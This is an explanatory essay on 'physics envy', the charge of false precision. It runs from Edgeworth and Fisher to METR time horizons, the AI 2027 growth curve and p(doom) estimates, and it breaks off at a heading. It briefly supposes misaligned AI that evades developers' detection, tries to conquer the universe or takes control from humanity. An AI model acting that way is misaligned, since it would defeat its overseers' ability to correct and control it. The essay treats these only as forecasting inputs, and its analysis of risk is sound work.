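# Physics envy: the charge of overquantifying ethics and risk

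## Where the term came from and what it accuses a field of

Physics envy is the charge that a field imitates the mathematical form of physics without the stable laws and plentiful data that justify it there, and so presents guesses as measurements. Biologists and economists were the early targets. Critics make the same charge in debates about artificial intelligence when they object that multiplying a 10% probability of human extinction from AI by eight billion lives is exact arithmetic on a guess.

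The people who do such arithmetic belong mostly to two overlapping groups. Members of the effective altruism movement use evidence and calculation to choose how to do the most good with their money or careers. Members of the rationalist community, which centers on the web forum LessWrong, encourage one another to reason with explicit probabilities. Both groups give much attention to existential risk, the risk of an event that would kill all of humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Many in both count advanced AI among the largest such risks.

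Their calculations start from subjective probabilities, or credences, which are numbers from 0 to 1 that express how strongly someone believes a claim. An insurer can count how many houses burned down last year, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count, so someone who gives that event a probability of 0.1 is reporting a state of mind. Roughly, they mean that they would regard odds of nine to one against it as fair.

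The next step is expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose, with invented figures, that a research programme costs $10 million and lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the programme saves 0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. A donor could compare that figure with the cost of saving a life by other means and move money accordingly. But nobody can measure whether the true reduction is closer to one in a million or one in a billion. If it is one in a billion, the programme saves eight lives in expectation, at $1.25 million each.

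### Physics as a model for ethics and economics

People were imitating physics before the phrase "physics envy" existed, and the imitation began in ethics as much as in economics. Drakopoulos (2014), in *Mathematical Psychics and Hydraulics*, traces it through the economists of the 1870s, when William Stanley Jevons compared economic theory to statics and Léon Walras expected mathematical economics to rank with astronomy. Drakopoulos finds its high point in Francis Ysidro Edgeworth's *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). On its first page, Edgeworth proposed an analogy between the principle of greatest happiness, which he considered the foundation of both ethics and economics, and the principle of maximum energy in physics.

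Edgeworth meant the analogy between pleasure and energy seriously. He supposed that every mental event accompanies a physical one, and that pleasure accompanies energy. Physicists had brought order to complicated phenomena by finding where energy is greatest, so he thought students of society could do the same with pleasure. Economists would study agents who each seek the most pleasure for themselves, and utilitarian moralists would look for the arrangement that produces the most pleasure in total.

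He also anticipated the objection that nobody had data on pleasure to compare with a physicist's data on energy. He answered that finding a maximum needs only "loose quantitative relations", and he cited hydrodynamics as a branch of physics in much the same position. In a simple case, two people share a fixed sum S. Both get pleasure f(x) from an amount x, and each extra pound adds less pleasure than the one before. Their total pleasure, f(x) + f(S − x), is greatest where f′(x) = f′(S − x), which is at x = S/2. Equal shares therefore give the most pleasure whatever the exact shape of f, and the proof requires no measurement.

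The difficulty comes when the two people differ. In a work of 1877 Edgeworth had adapted a law of the psychologist Gustav Fechner, relating sensation to stimulus, and wrote pleasure as

π = k[f(y) − f(β)]

where y is the stimulus, β the weakest stimulus that gives any pleasure, and k the person's capacity for pleasure. Let f be the logarithm, as in Fechner's law, and let one person have twice the k of the other. The total is now greatest when that person gets two thirds of the money. The derivation is sound, but the answer depends on a ratio of capacities for which no instrument exists. It also depends on the assumption that one person's pleasure and another's belong on the same scale, which Edgeworth took over from the utilitarians, for whom, he wrote, "all pleasures are commensurable".

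The American economist Irving Fisher, whose doctoral supervisors included the physicist Willard Gibbs, worked out the analogy term by term. Drakopoulos reprints a table of correspondences from Fisher's 1892 thesis, and these rows come from that table. Marginal utility, in the third row, is the satisfaction that one more unit of a good brings.

| In mechanics | In economics |
|---|---|
| A particle | An individual |
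| Space | Commodity |
| Force | Marginal utility or disutility |
| Energy | Utility |
| Equilibrium where net energy is at a maximum | Equilibrium where gain is at a maximum |

Fisher also built a hydraulic machine of vessels, tubes and levers, in which the water settled at a level that represented market equilibrium. By 1911 he was describing the quantity theory of money, on which prices rise in proportion to the money supply, as a law no less exact than the one relating the pressure and density of a gas. Some colleagues objected, decades before the complaint got its present name. When another speaker remarked that economics is not physics, Fisher replied, "No, but its method is the method of physics", in a discussion that the *American Economic Review* printed in 1916.

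### The phrase

The term emerged in the decades after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made physicists famous. Peter Middleton, a professor of English who wrote *Physics Envy*, about American poets and science, told Inside Higher Ed that from the late 1940s to the 1970s psychologists, sociologists, biologists, economists and even literary theorists borrowed analogies from physics, hoping to look more rigorous. In *Science Is a Sacred Cow* (1950), Anthony Standen wrote that biologists were "fascinated and overawed by the superior prestige of exact physical science" and felt obliged to imitate it, though their real strength lay in observation and analogy (quoted in Today in Science History's *Biology Quotes*).

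Middleton dates the phrase to the early 1970s. RationalWiki's *Physics envy* credits it to the biologist Joel E. Cohen, in a 1971 issue of *Science*. The credit is second-hand, since the footnote leads to an item called "Physics Envy is the Curse of Biology" rather than to the journal. Other writers use similar wording. Gratzer (2011), in *Biophysics*, says physics envy was "once described as the curse of biology" but doesn't name who said it, and an editor of the *Journal of Theoretical Biology*, in The Independent's *Why we're jealous of the physicists*, calls it the biologist's curse.

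Cohen, who may have coined the phrase, had a doctorate in applied mathematics and favored its use in biology. In *Mathematics Is Biology's Next Microscope, Only Better*, Cohen (2004) predicted an "explosive synergy" between mathematics and biology that would enrich both. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr used the phrase with more hostility. In an interview for Web of Stories, he described a burst of new biological ideas between 1828 and 1866, followed by a much slower century. He partly blamed biologists who wanted to state everything in laws and mathematics because physicists had persuaded them that physics was the only really good science.

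Friedrich Hayek gave economists the most influential version of the argument in his 1974 Nobel lecture, without using the phrase. He called the error scientism, which he had defined some thirty years earlier as "a mechanical and uncritical application of habits of thought to fields different" from those where the habits had formed. In physics, he argued, observers can usually measure the factors that matter. In an economy, prices and wages depend on what millions of people separately know and want, and no observer can collect all of that information. Economists therefore tend to build theories from the quantities that happen to have statistics and treat the rest as if it did not exist. Hayek objected to economists who put numbers into equations describing the general pattern of a market and then advised governments on the result. He accepted the equations themselves, and in this he agreed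 with Edgeworth about loose relations.

The historian of economics Philip Mirowski made the detailed case in *More Heat than Light* (1989). He argued that the founders of modern economic theory took their equations from the energy physics of the mid-nineteenth century, replacing energy with utility and treating trade as a kind of motion through a space of commodities. In physics, that mathematics rests on the conservation of energy, but on Mirowski's account the economists never settled what an economy conserves. People often cite him as an opponent of mathematics in economics, and Postrel (2007), in *Physics Envy and All That*, at first named him as the probable pioneer of the accusation. A reader, David Gordon, pointed out under the post that Mirowski did not coin the phrase and that his complaint was that economists had imitated outdated physics.

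### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who accuses a field of physics envy may be making any of four claims. The first is that the field's members use mathematics because they want the prestige of physicists. The second is that its methods do not suit its subject. The third is false precision, or stating numbers more exactly than the evidence supports. The fourth is that a calculation forces different kinds of value onto one scale. Critics tend not to separate these claims, although each needs different evidence.

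The word "envy" refers only to the claim about motive. Postrel, an economist by approach and a defender of formal models, considers it a deliberate Freudian insult that portrays economists as people too dim for physics who play dress-up instead. Smith (2015), in *Economists don't have "physics envy"*, takes the claim literally and denies it. He observes that economists earn more than physicists and that the public treats them as experts on everything from marriage to restaurants. Economists also prefer theories derived from axioms about human behaviour, whereas physicists prefer symmetry. Smith makes an exception for financial engineers, who use much of the physicists' mathematics and have reason to wish it worked as well for them.

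An analyst's motive doesn't show that a calculation is wrong, whoever is right about the psychology. If the invented research programme lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation, even if its analyst badly wants to be taken for a physicist. Rejecting the calculation because of that motive would be what Postrel calls a simple genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an idea by its origin. The history of biology supports him. As Gratzer tells it, physicists and physical chemists who moved into biology after the war largely created molecular biology, much of which centred on working out molecular structures. Mathematical ambition also produced Dorothy Wrinch's "cyclol" theory, an elegant geometrical scheme for the structure of proteins that convinced the chemist Irving Langmuir but was wrong. The prestige of physics was behind both, so it cannot explain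 why one succeeded and the other failed.

Motive is relevant when there is no calculation to check. Someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe without showing how they got it is asking for trust, so a listener can fairly ask what they gain by sounding exact.

The claim of mismatch is more serious. Defenders mainly reply that a shared equation need not be an imitation. Money at compound interest grows as e^(rt) and a radioactive sample shrinks as e^(−λt) because in both cases the rate of change is proportional to the amount present. Anything that meets this condition follows an exponential curve. Postrel adds that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes derived their option-pricing equation without knowing of its connection to the physics of freezing lakes, and he asks whether biologists who apply game theory to animals have "economics envy". Smith makes a related point about the word "equilibrium",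 which economists use for the solution of almost any system of equations in a model, but which critics take for a borrowed notion of forces at rest.

This reply works against anyone who infers a mismatch only from how a page looks. It also shows that a critic would have to establish that the condition behind the equation fails in the new subject. Thomas Malthus's work is an example of such a failure. Gordon raised it against Postrel, who had cited Malthus as an early user of exponential growth. Postrel answered that Malthus had the right mathematical form for population growth but wrongly assumed that fertility would stay high as people grew richer and that farmers could not raise their yields so far. That is a fair defence of the exponential function, but it also describes the problem well, because the growth rate did not stay constant as Malthus needed it to. Postrel concedes the general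 point in the same discussion, saying that he envies physics for the clarity of its empirical problems and "the stability and uniformity of the systems they study".

Extinction by AI lacks that stability, because it would happen only once and the technology changes every few months. Whether a probability can still mean something under those conditions is a separate dispute. Andrew Lo and Mark Mueller, who put "physics envy" in the title of a 2010 paper on finance, tried to settle it by sorting uncertainty into levels.

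False precision can occur even where the method fits. Eric Raymond, a programmer and former mathematician, commented on Postrel's post that people who write economic regularities as equations tend to overrate the accuracy of the results and forget that some of their terms are fudge factors. Postrel conceded that economic figures are sometimes more precise than accurate. He gave the example of the consumer price index, because the statisticians who compile it must judge what counts as a new product and how much an improvement is worth.

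His case for formal models is instead that they can expose bad reasoning. For fifty years economists talked about "limit pricing", in which an established firm keeps its prices low to scare off newcomers. Game theorists then showed that the tactic could work only if the newcomers were uncertain about the firm's costs in very particular ways. That result contains no estimated numbers, so Raymond's criticism doesn't apply to it. The economist Peter Klein made nearly the same distinction in his reply to Postrel, writing that the serious critics accept abstract and rigorous reasoning but resist the language of mathematics and the attempt to quantify things they regard as qualitative. By that standard, the calculation for the research programme is useful because it shows that the result depends entirely on the size of the reduction in risk, but the figure of $1,250 per life is harder to defend.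 Reporting a range from $1,250 to $1.25 million would be more honest, although both ends would still be guesses.

Better data would not settle the fourth claim. A donor might know for certain that one grant will prevent ten deaths and another will prevent a hundred cases of blindness, and still be unable to compare them by calculation without first deciding how many cases of blindness equal a death. Edgeworth dealt with this problem by assuming that all pleasures share a scale, and Fisher by measuring every good in units of utility. Critics who doubt that such a scale exists are disputing a thesis in moral philosophy.

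### The charge against effective altruists and rationalists

Critics of effective altruism and of the rationalists seldom use the phrase "physics envy", which still appears mainly in arguments about biology, economics and finance. When rationalists accuse one another of "physics bias", they are usually arguing about what counts as science. Critics make much the same charge under other names, each covering some of the four claims.

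The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write of "pseudo-quantification" in forecasts of AI catastrophe, a charge that combines mismatch with false precision. "Economism" is the complaint about the single scale, that effective altruists treat moral questions as problems of allocation. Its most direct precedent is Edgeworth, because a donor who ranks causes by expected lives saved per dollar is attempting in practice the maximisation that Edgeworth could only sketch. "Mathematical authority" is closest to the old charge about prestige, but it concerns the people who read the result rather than the person who calculates it. Readers may give a number more weight than the same opinion in words, even if the analyst has no wish to resemble a physicist and attaches every proper caveat.

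## When is a precise number justified?

Readers are sometimes right to give a number extra weight. The owner of a roulette wheel knows the exact odds of every bet, while nobody knows the odds of peace in the Middle East within five years. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for randomness that statistical analysis can handle and "uncertainty" for the rest, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty. He drew this distinction to explain profits. Firms that take on measurable risks earn little because competitors can easily do the same, and the extraordinary returns go to firms that take on uncertainty.

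After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, Lo and Mueller's *WARNING* (2010) refined Knight's two categories into five levels, using a casino as the running example.

| Level | What the analyst knows | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Complete certainty | The laws and the starting conditions, and so the outcome | A planet's orbit under Newton's laws |
| 2. Risk without uncertainty | Every possible outcome and its exact probability | An honest casino that posts its odds |
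| 3. Fully reducible uncertainty | Every possible outcome, but not the probabilities, which stay fixed and which data can reveal | An honest casino that does not post its odds |
| 4. Partially reducible uncertainty | Only part of the process behind the data | A casino that may be dishonest and changes its rules without notice |
| 5. Irreducible uncertainty | Nothing that would support a probability | The deepest questions of theology |

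Lo and Mueller argue that when quantitative models fail in economics and finance, the cause is almost always a mismatch between the level of uncertainty and the method. They support this with two worked examples, a spring and a stock-trading strategy, rather than a survey of failed models, so "almost always" is their judgment. A subject's level can change as people come to understand it. Three thousand years ago a solar eclipse was a mysterious omen at level 5, but astronomers now predict eclipses with certainty.

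### The spring

A spring pulls a block back and forth across a frictionless surface. The block's position at time t is

x(t) = A cos(ωt + φ)

where A is the amplitude, ω the frequency and φ the phase, which fixes where in its cycle the block starts. With A = 2, ω = 1.5 and φ = 0.5, the position at t = 3.5 is 2 cos(5.75) = 1.7224. At level 1 all four decimals are justified.

For level 2, Lo and Mueller add normally distributed noise with a known standard deviation of 0.15. The block now has a 95% chance of being within 1.96 × 0.15 of the old answer, 1.7224, or between 1.4284 and 2.0164. Reporting 1.7224 alone would be false precision, but the ends of the interval are still exact.

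At level 3 the analyst doesn't know the amplitude, frequency, phase or noise, but all of them stay fixed. Lo and Mueller simulated a block that completes a cycle every hour and recorded its position once a minute for a day. Even with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1, the 1,440 observations gave an excellent estimate of the frequency.

At level 4 the rules themselves change. The block switches at random between two springs, one with a 30-minute cycle and the other with a 60-minute cycle. If it usually stays with one spring for hours, an analyst can pick out both frequencies. If it switches every few seconds, it behaves much like a block on a single spring of intermediate frequency. The analysis is hard when the time between switches is close to the length of the cycles, because the data then don't clearly show what produced them. When Lo and Mueller added noise to this case, the two frequencies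 began to emerge only in a dataset 50 times larger. An analyst who had estimated every parameter might still forecast badly without knowing which spring was acting at that moment.

This example involves less uncertainty than Lo and Mueller's definition of level 4 requires, which is uncertainty that even infinite data cannot reduce to known odds. Their block switches regimes with a constant probability, so an analyst who guessed the structure could estimate that probability too. They concede that a single "meta-model" can in principle cover all the regimes. The definition fits better where an unprecedented regime can appear, since past data contain no evidence of it.

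For level 4 they recommend Bayesian methods, in which the analyst starts with a credence and revises it as evidence arrives. Their paper therefore does not condemn subjective probability, despite its title. They think only level 5 cannot be meaningfully quantified, and they expect few subjects to belong there.

William Easterly, an economist at New York University, applied the levels to foreign aid in *Physics Envy in Development (even worse than in Finance!)*, a post for the university's Development Research Institute. He argued that development economists believe they are at level 2 or 3 when they are at level 4, and so keep looking for one grand theory of why countries grow rich. He thought this error was more likely in development economics than in finance, where theory is more developed and yields more precise hypotheses. He tentatively suggested a remedy similar to Hayek's, in which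 people solve the smaller problems they understand, so that no planner needs a model of the whole. That advice is harder to follow when the danger is a single event that would affect everyone.

### Extrapolating AI progress

Many forecasts of when AI might become dangerous start from a measurement by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the method. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR estimates how long each task takes a person. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each agent METR fits a curve, which in simplified form is

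p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the agent's chance of success at a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t = h the chance is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the task, and the agent itself usually finishes much faster than a person would.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours in November, doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continues, the horizon after m months will be 27 × 2^(m/3.6) hours, or about 270 hours after a year. With the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in March 2025, it would be about 90 hours. After two years, the horizon would be about 2,700 hours at the faster rate and 290 at the slower one.

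The starting point is uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that one model's estimated horizon of about 12 hours on METR's earlier tasks had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the tasks were long enough to test it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results without treating the human completion times as exact. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, as expected, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate.

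*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for an AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

These are mostly level 3 problems, which more tasks and more human attempts would reduce. Whether the trend will last is a level 4 question, because the pace has changed before. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at roughly 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links a similar speed-up in several other measures to the 2024 arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That looks more like a change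 in the underlying process than noise around a fixed rate. The pace could change again in either direction. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, but by November the horizon was still growing about tenfold a year.

Cotra's own forecasts show how hard this is, even for a specialist who now works at METR. In January 2026, Cotra expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. After a strong new result in February, Cotra raised the estimate to more than 100 hours. The horizon measured in November was 27 hours, much closer to the January forecast, but METR had changed its tasks since February, so the two measurements are not strictly comparable.

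Even a reliable trend would describe only the kind of work in the tests. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and that its staff considered none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google about AI use inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A forecaster who reads "270 hours" as 270 hours of any office work is making an assumption that adds much more uncertainty than the measurement error does.

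### The AI 2027 growth curve

The choice of curve caused a long dispute in 2025 over *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in that year. Its authors published a simulation of when AI would surpass human programmers, and they gave about 40% of their probability to growth faster than exponential. In that version the 80% time horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked out the consequence. The time needed for all future doublings is a geometric series:

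4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whereas an ordinary exponential with the same start would reach 256 hours. The 45 months don't depend on the starting horizon, so an AI that could do only a billionth of a second of human work would also reach an infinite horizon in that time. A Reddit user ran a similar test in the simulation, lowering the start from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still in 2026.

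The critic, a computational physicist, was charging the forecasters with mismatch. Infinitely many curves grow faster than an exponential, and a recent speed-up in METR's data doesn't single out the one they chose. The forecasters had argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks may demand less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks, but they had no measurement showing that each doubling gets 10% easier. The original version of the model also treated the 10% as certain, although it was among the numbers that most affected the forecast.

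The simulation did switch to another method once the horizon passed a threshold, so it never used the infinite part of the curve. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked the critique for errors and agreed to several changes. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts much of the criticism of the curve but defends using imperfect models. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces many of the disagreements to differing views on how closely a model must match past data. Because the forecasters had published their model, critics could find the guessed 10% that set the date when the curve became infinite, but a reader who saw only the final graph would not have known about that guess.

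The forecast itself may still be right. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. They cite METR's estimate that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. That would put the acceleration five months ahead of their scenario. The estimate is new evidence for early dates, but it doesn't justify the old curve, which would have given an infinite horizon from almost any starting point.

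### Numbers for unique events

None of this rules out stating a degree of belief. The blogger Scott Alexander defends the practice in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). People already call a landing on Mars by 2050 "unlikely", and they need a way to distinguish that from the much smaller chance of reaching another galaxy. Percentages give them a shared scale with a hundred grades. Alexander also points to Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. If events to which they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, then 17% is a better guide to action than 38%, whether or not philosophers would call it a probability.

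Alexander answers the complaint that giving a number hides ignorance with three cases: a fair coin, a coin with an unknown bias, and an unfamiliar process with two outcomes in an unknown order. The right probability of "heads" is 50% in all three, even though the speaker knows much more about some than others. Alexander concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and that anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask.

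That is correct for one toss, but the missing information matters in further calculations. The chance of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024 for the fair coin. For the other coin, it is 1 in 11 if every possible bias is equally likely. An analyst given only the 50% figure could not tell which answer applied.

Alexander extends the argument to AI. He argues that someone with no knowledge should give 50% to the claim that AI will destroy the world, and that people who find this absurd do so because they know relevant things, such as that most technologies have not destroyed it. The 50% figure is weak because it depends on how the outcomes are divided. Complete ignorance suggests one half if the outcomes are destruction and survival, but one third if survival is split into a good future and a bad one. *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, a podcast episode that answers all five of Alexander's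 arguments, also criticizes the 50% rule. His case for stating a credence doesn't depend on this rule, since nobody is completely ignorant about AI.

Experiments can test whether the extra digits carry information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) opens with an example of a verbal estimate that was misunderstood. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and Kennedy took this to mean good odds.

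Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made in tournaments between 2011 and 2015, on 380 questions about events such as elections and nuclear tests. They scored the forecasts by squared error, so a forecast of 60% has an error of 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Then they sorted the forecasts into a few categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and scored them again. The table gives the average increase in error. Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers in each year.

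| Categories | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven unequal ones, from official US intelligence phrases | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal ones | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| Three, such as low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236.1% |
| Two, roughly "likely" and "unlikely" | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562.0% |

The very large figures for superforecasters partly reflect how small their errors were before rounding. A forecast of 2% for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounded to 25%, the midpoint of the lower half, it scores 0.0625, about 156 times as much. The median loss for superforecasters was still very large, at 141.7% with two categories.

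This is strong evidence that numbers add something to vague words, even in a field as complicated as world politics. It is weaker evidence for using single percentage points. Most people lost little accuracy with seven well-defined categories, and the average superforecaster could reliably use about eleven, each some nine percentage points wide. The test was deliberately conservative, so the true number may be higher, but it doesn't establish Alexander's claim that a superforecaster's 23% is more informative than 20%. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, granted in an email quoted by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision "can be real".

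The tournaments also didn't test forecasts like those about AI. Forecasts were made an average of 76 days before their questions closed, and none were made several years ahead. The forecasters could also learn from their results, which people predicting human extinction cannot do.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

An analyst who distrusts a single number can give a range. The theory of imprecise probabilities represents a person's belief as a set of probabilities, so someone might hold that the chance of an event is between 1% and 20% and decline to be more exact. Friedman and colleagues object that if every value in a range is equally likely, the range gives the same expected value as its midpoint. But a person who gives a range may have no grounds for calling its values equally likely.

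The choice of midpoint can also be arbitrary. The hypothetical $10 million research programme saves between 8 and 8,000 lives in expectation, depending on how far it lowers the risk of extinction. The ordinary midpoint is about 4,000 lives. But when a range covers several powers of ten, an analyst might reasonably use the geometric mean instead, which is √(8 × 8,000), or about 250 lives.

Reporting the whole range avoids that choice, but it may not rank the options. Suppose a health charity can save 2,000 lives with the same $10 million. The programme is better than the charity at only one end of the range, so a donor who requires one option to win at every value can't choose between them. A donor who looks at the worst case will pick the charity, while one who looks at the best case will pick the programme. The two options are equal if the programme lowers the risk by one in four million.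 To rank them, the donor needs to judge only whether the true reduction is larger or smaller than that, which can't be determined from a range that includes values on both sides.

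## Probabilities of AI catastrophe

Many people who worry about AI give a single number rather than a range: their p(doom), or probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The same percentage can mean different things depending on which outcome a person has in mind, how soon it must happen and what they assume about the world in the meantime. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes two figures of about 10% and gives a deadline only for the first. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

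Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe can vary several times over depending on which outcome is being estimated. One forecaster on the Effective Altruism Forum gave doom a 20% to 30% chance but literal extinction less than 5%. The higher figure also includes futures in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but lose control over what happens to them.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts about AI every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the experts' median answers. The middle column comes from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), and the rest comes from its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it matches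 or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | No condition | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The same panel's figure for the same outcome runs from 0.08% to 10%, a factor of 125, depending on the date and the scenario.

Most p(doom) figures also depend on an unstated assumption about how people will respond. Some LEAP panelists expected a smaller disaster to force governments to act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Someone who reasons this way can have a low p(doom) because they expect strong precautions, so their low figure is no reason to drop those precautions. Astronomers can avoid this problem by estimating how often asteroids would hit Earth if nobody tried to deflect them. AI has no similar baseline, because companies already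 work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them.

Even what a number measures can be unclear. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress. The panelists had been predicting what share of the panel would later say that rapid progress had happened, and the institute corrected the wording after readers objected. If every panelist were certain that the panel would split 23 to 77, they would still answer 23%.

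### How one estimate reached 2.76%

In June 2025 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum published a p(doom) of 2.76% for the period to 2040 and showed the full calculation. The contributor had just debated Liron Shapira, who puts the chance of doom within our lifetimes at about 50%, and used Shapira's list of eleven reasons why AI might not destroy humanity. The contributor estimated a 15% chance that AI will not outperform people at all significant cognitive tasks by 2040, a 30% chance that intelligence brings moral goodness, a 20% chance that developers will catch and stop a misaligned AI, and a 50% chance that the most powerful AI will not try to conquer the universe. The contributor also estimated a 20% chance that researchers will be able to align a superintelligent AI, with an 80% chance of a good future if they do, and gave three other reasons 1% each.

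A flowchart combined these answers into a baseline of 30.63%. The contributor then multiplied the baseline by three "Bayes factors" for outside evidence. Past predictions of doom have failed (0.75), superforecasters mostly think humanity will be fine (0.2), and AI developers and officials behave as if they agree (0.6):

0.3063 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.0276

The last step wrongly multiplies the probability of doom by three Bayes factors. A Bayes factor measures how much evidence multiplies the odds of a claim, which are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 30.63% corresponds to odds of 0.3063/0.6937, or about 0.44. The three factors reduce the odds to 0.04, which is a probability of 3.8%. Multiplying the probability directly also means that the result could not have exceeded 9%, even if the flowchart had made doom certain.

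Correcting the method therefore moves the estimate by one percentage point, a hundred times the size of its last decimal place. The inputs matter even more. With 0.4 in place of 0.2 for the superforecasters, the contributor's method gives 5.5%. The 0.2 relied on a study that had deliberately recruited people sceptical of AI risk, and the three factors overlap, because superforecasters already know that earlier predictions of doom were wrong. The contributor admitted that the 80% for a good future was "based on nothing but vibes", and had believed before starting that the answer lay between 1% and 5%. The decimals in 2.76% are accurate as multiplication but carry no information about AI. "A few percent" would have been as informative, although the published working let readers find the weak steps.

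### The case against using p(doom) in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government must justify restrictions to the people it restricts. If the justification is a probability, the forecaster must be able to explain where it came from. They argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by a record of good judgment, but that none of these works for estimating the risk of extinction from AI.

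Induction needs a reference class, the set of past cases from which an analyst estimates the probability of a new one. Car insurers use accidents among similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they choose. The choice is harder in politics. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but a forecaster could compare a Greek exit with other broken treaties or forced changes of currency. For AI, forecasters have tried reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these indicates whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They concede that AI differs from insurance and politics in degree, since no reference class is ever uniquely correct.

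Deduction works for asteroids, the exception among existential risks. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can relate an impact's energy to its frequency and extrapolate to impacts that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and destroy agriculture. There is no comparable theory of how companies, governments and future AI systems behave.

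Forecasters could try to copy the asteroid method by counting smaller AI disasters, which Harford notes are observable and may be evidence about larger ones. LEAP's experts give a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Extrapolating from a disaster that killed 50 people to one that killed 800 million, which would be 16 million times as deadly, requires a curve relating frequency to size. If frequency were inversely proportional to size, the larger disaster would be 16 million times rarer, but if it fell with the square root of size, the larger disaster would be only 4,000 times rarer. Physics and a long record of impacts limit the choice of curve for asteroids. Nobody knows the curve for AI disasters, or whether an AI takeover would belong on the same one as a failed power grid.

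That leaves judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can show that a forecaster's judgment about extinction is good. If an excellent election forecaster announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would be convinced, because skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to aliens. Nobody could check a forecast of extinction afterwards, either. They also argue that ordinary scoring can hardly detect a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks.

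### Scoring a forecaster who never goes below 1%

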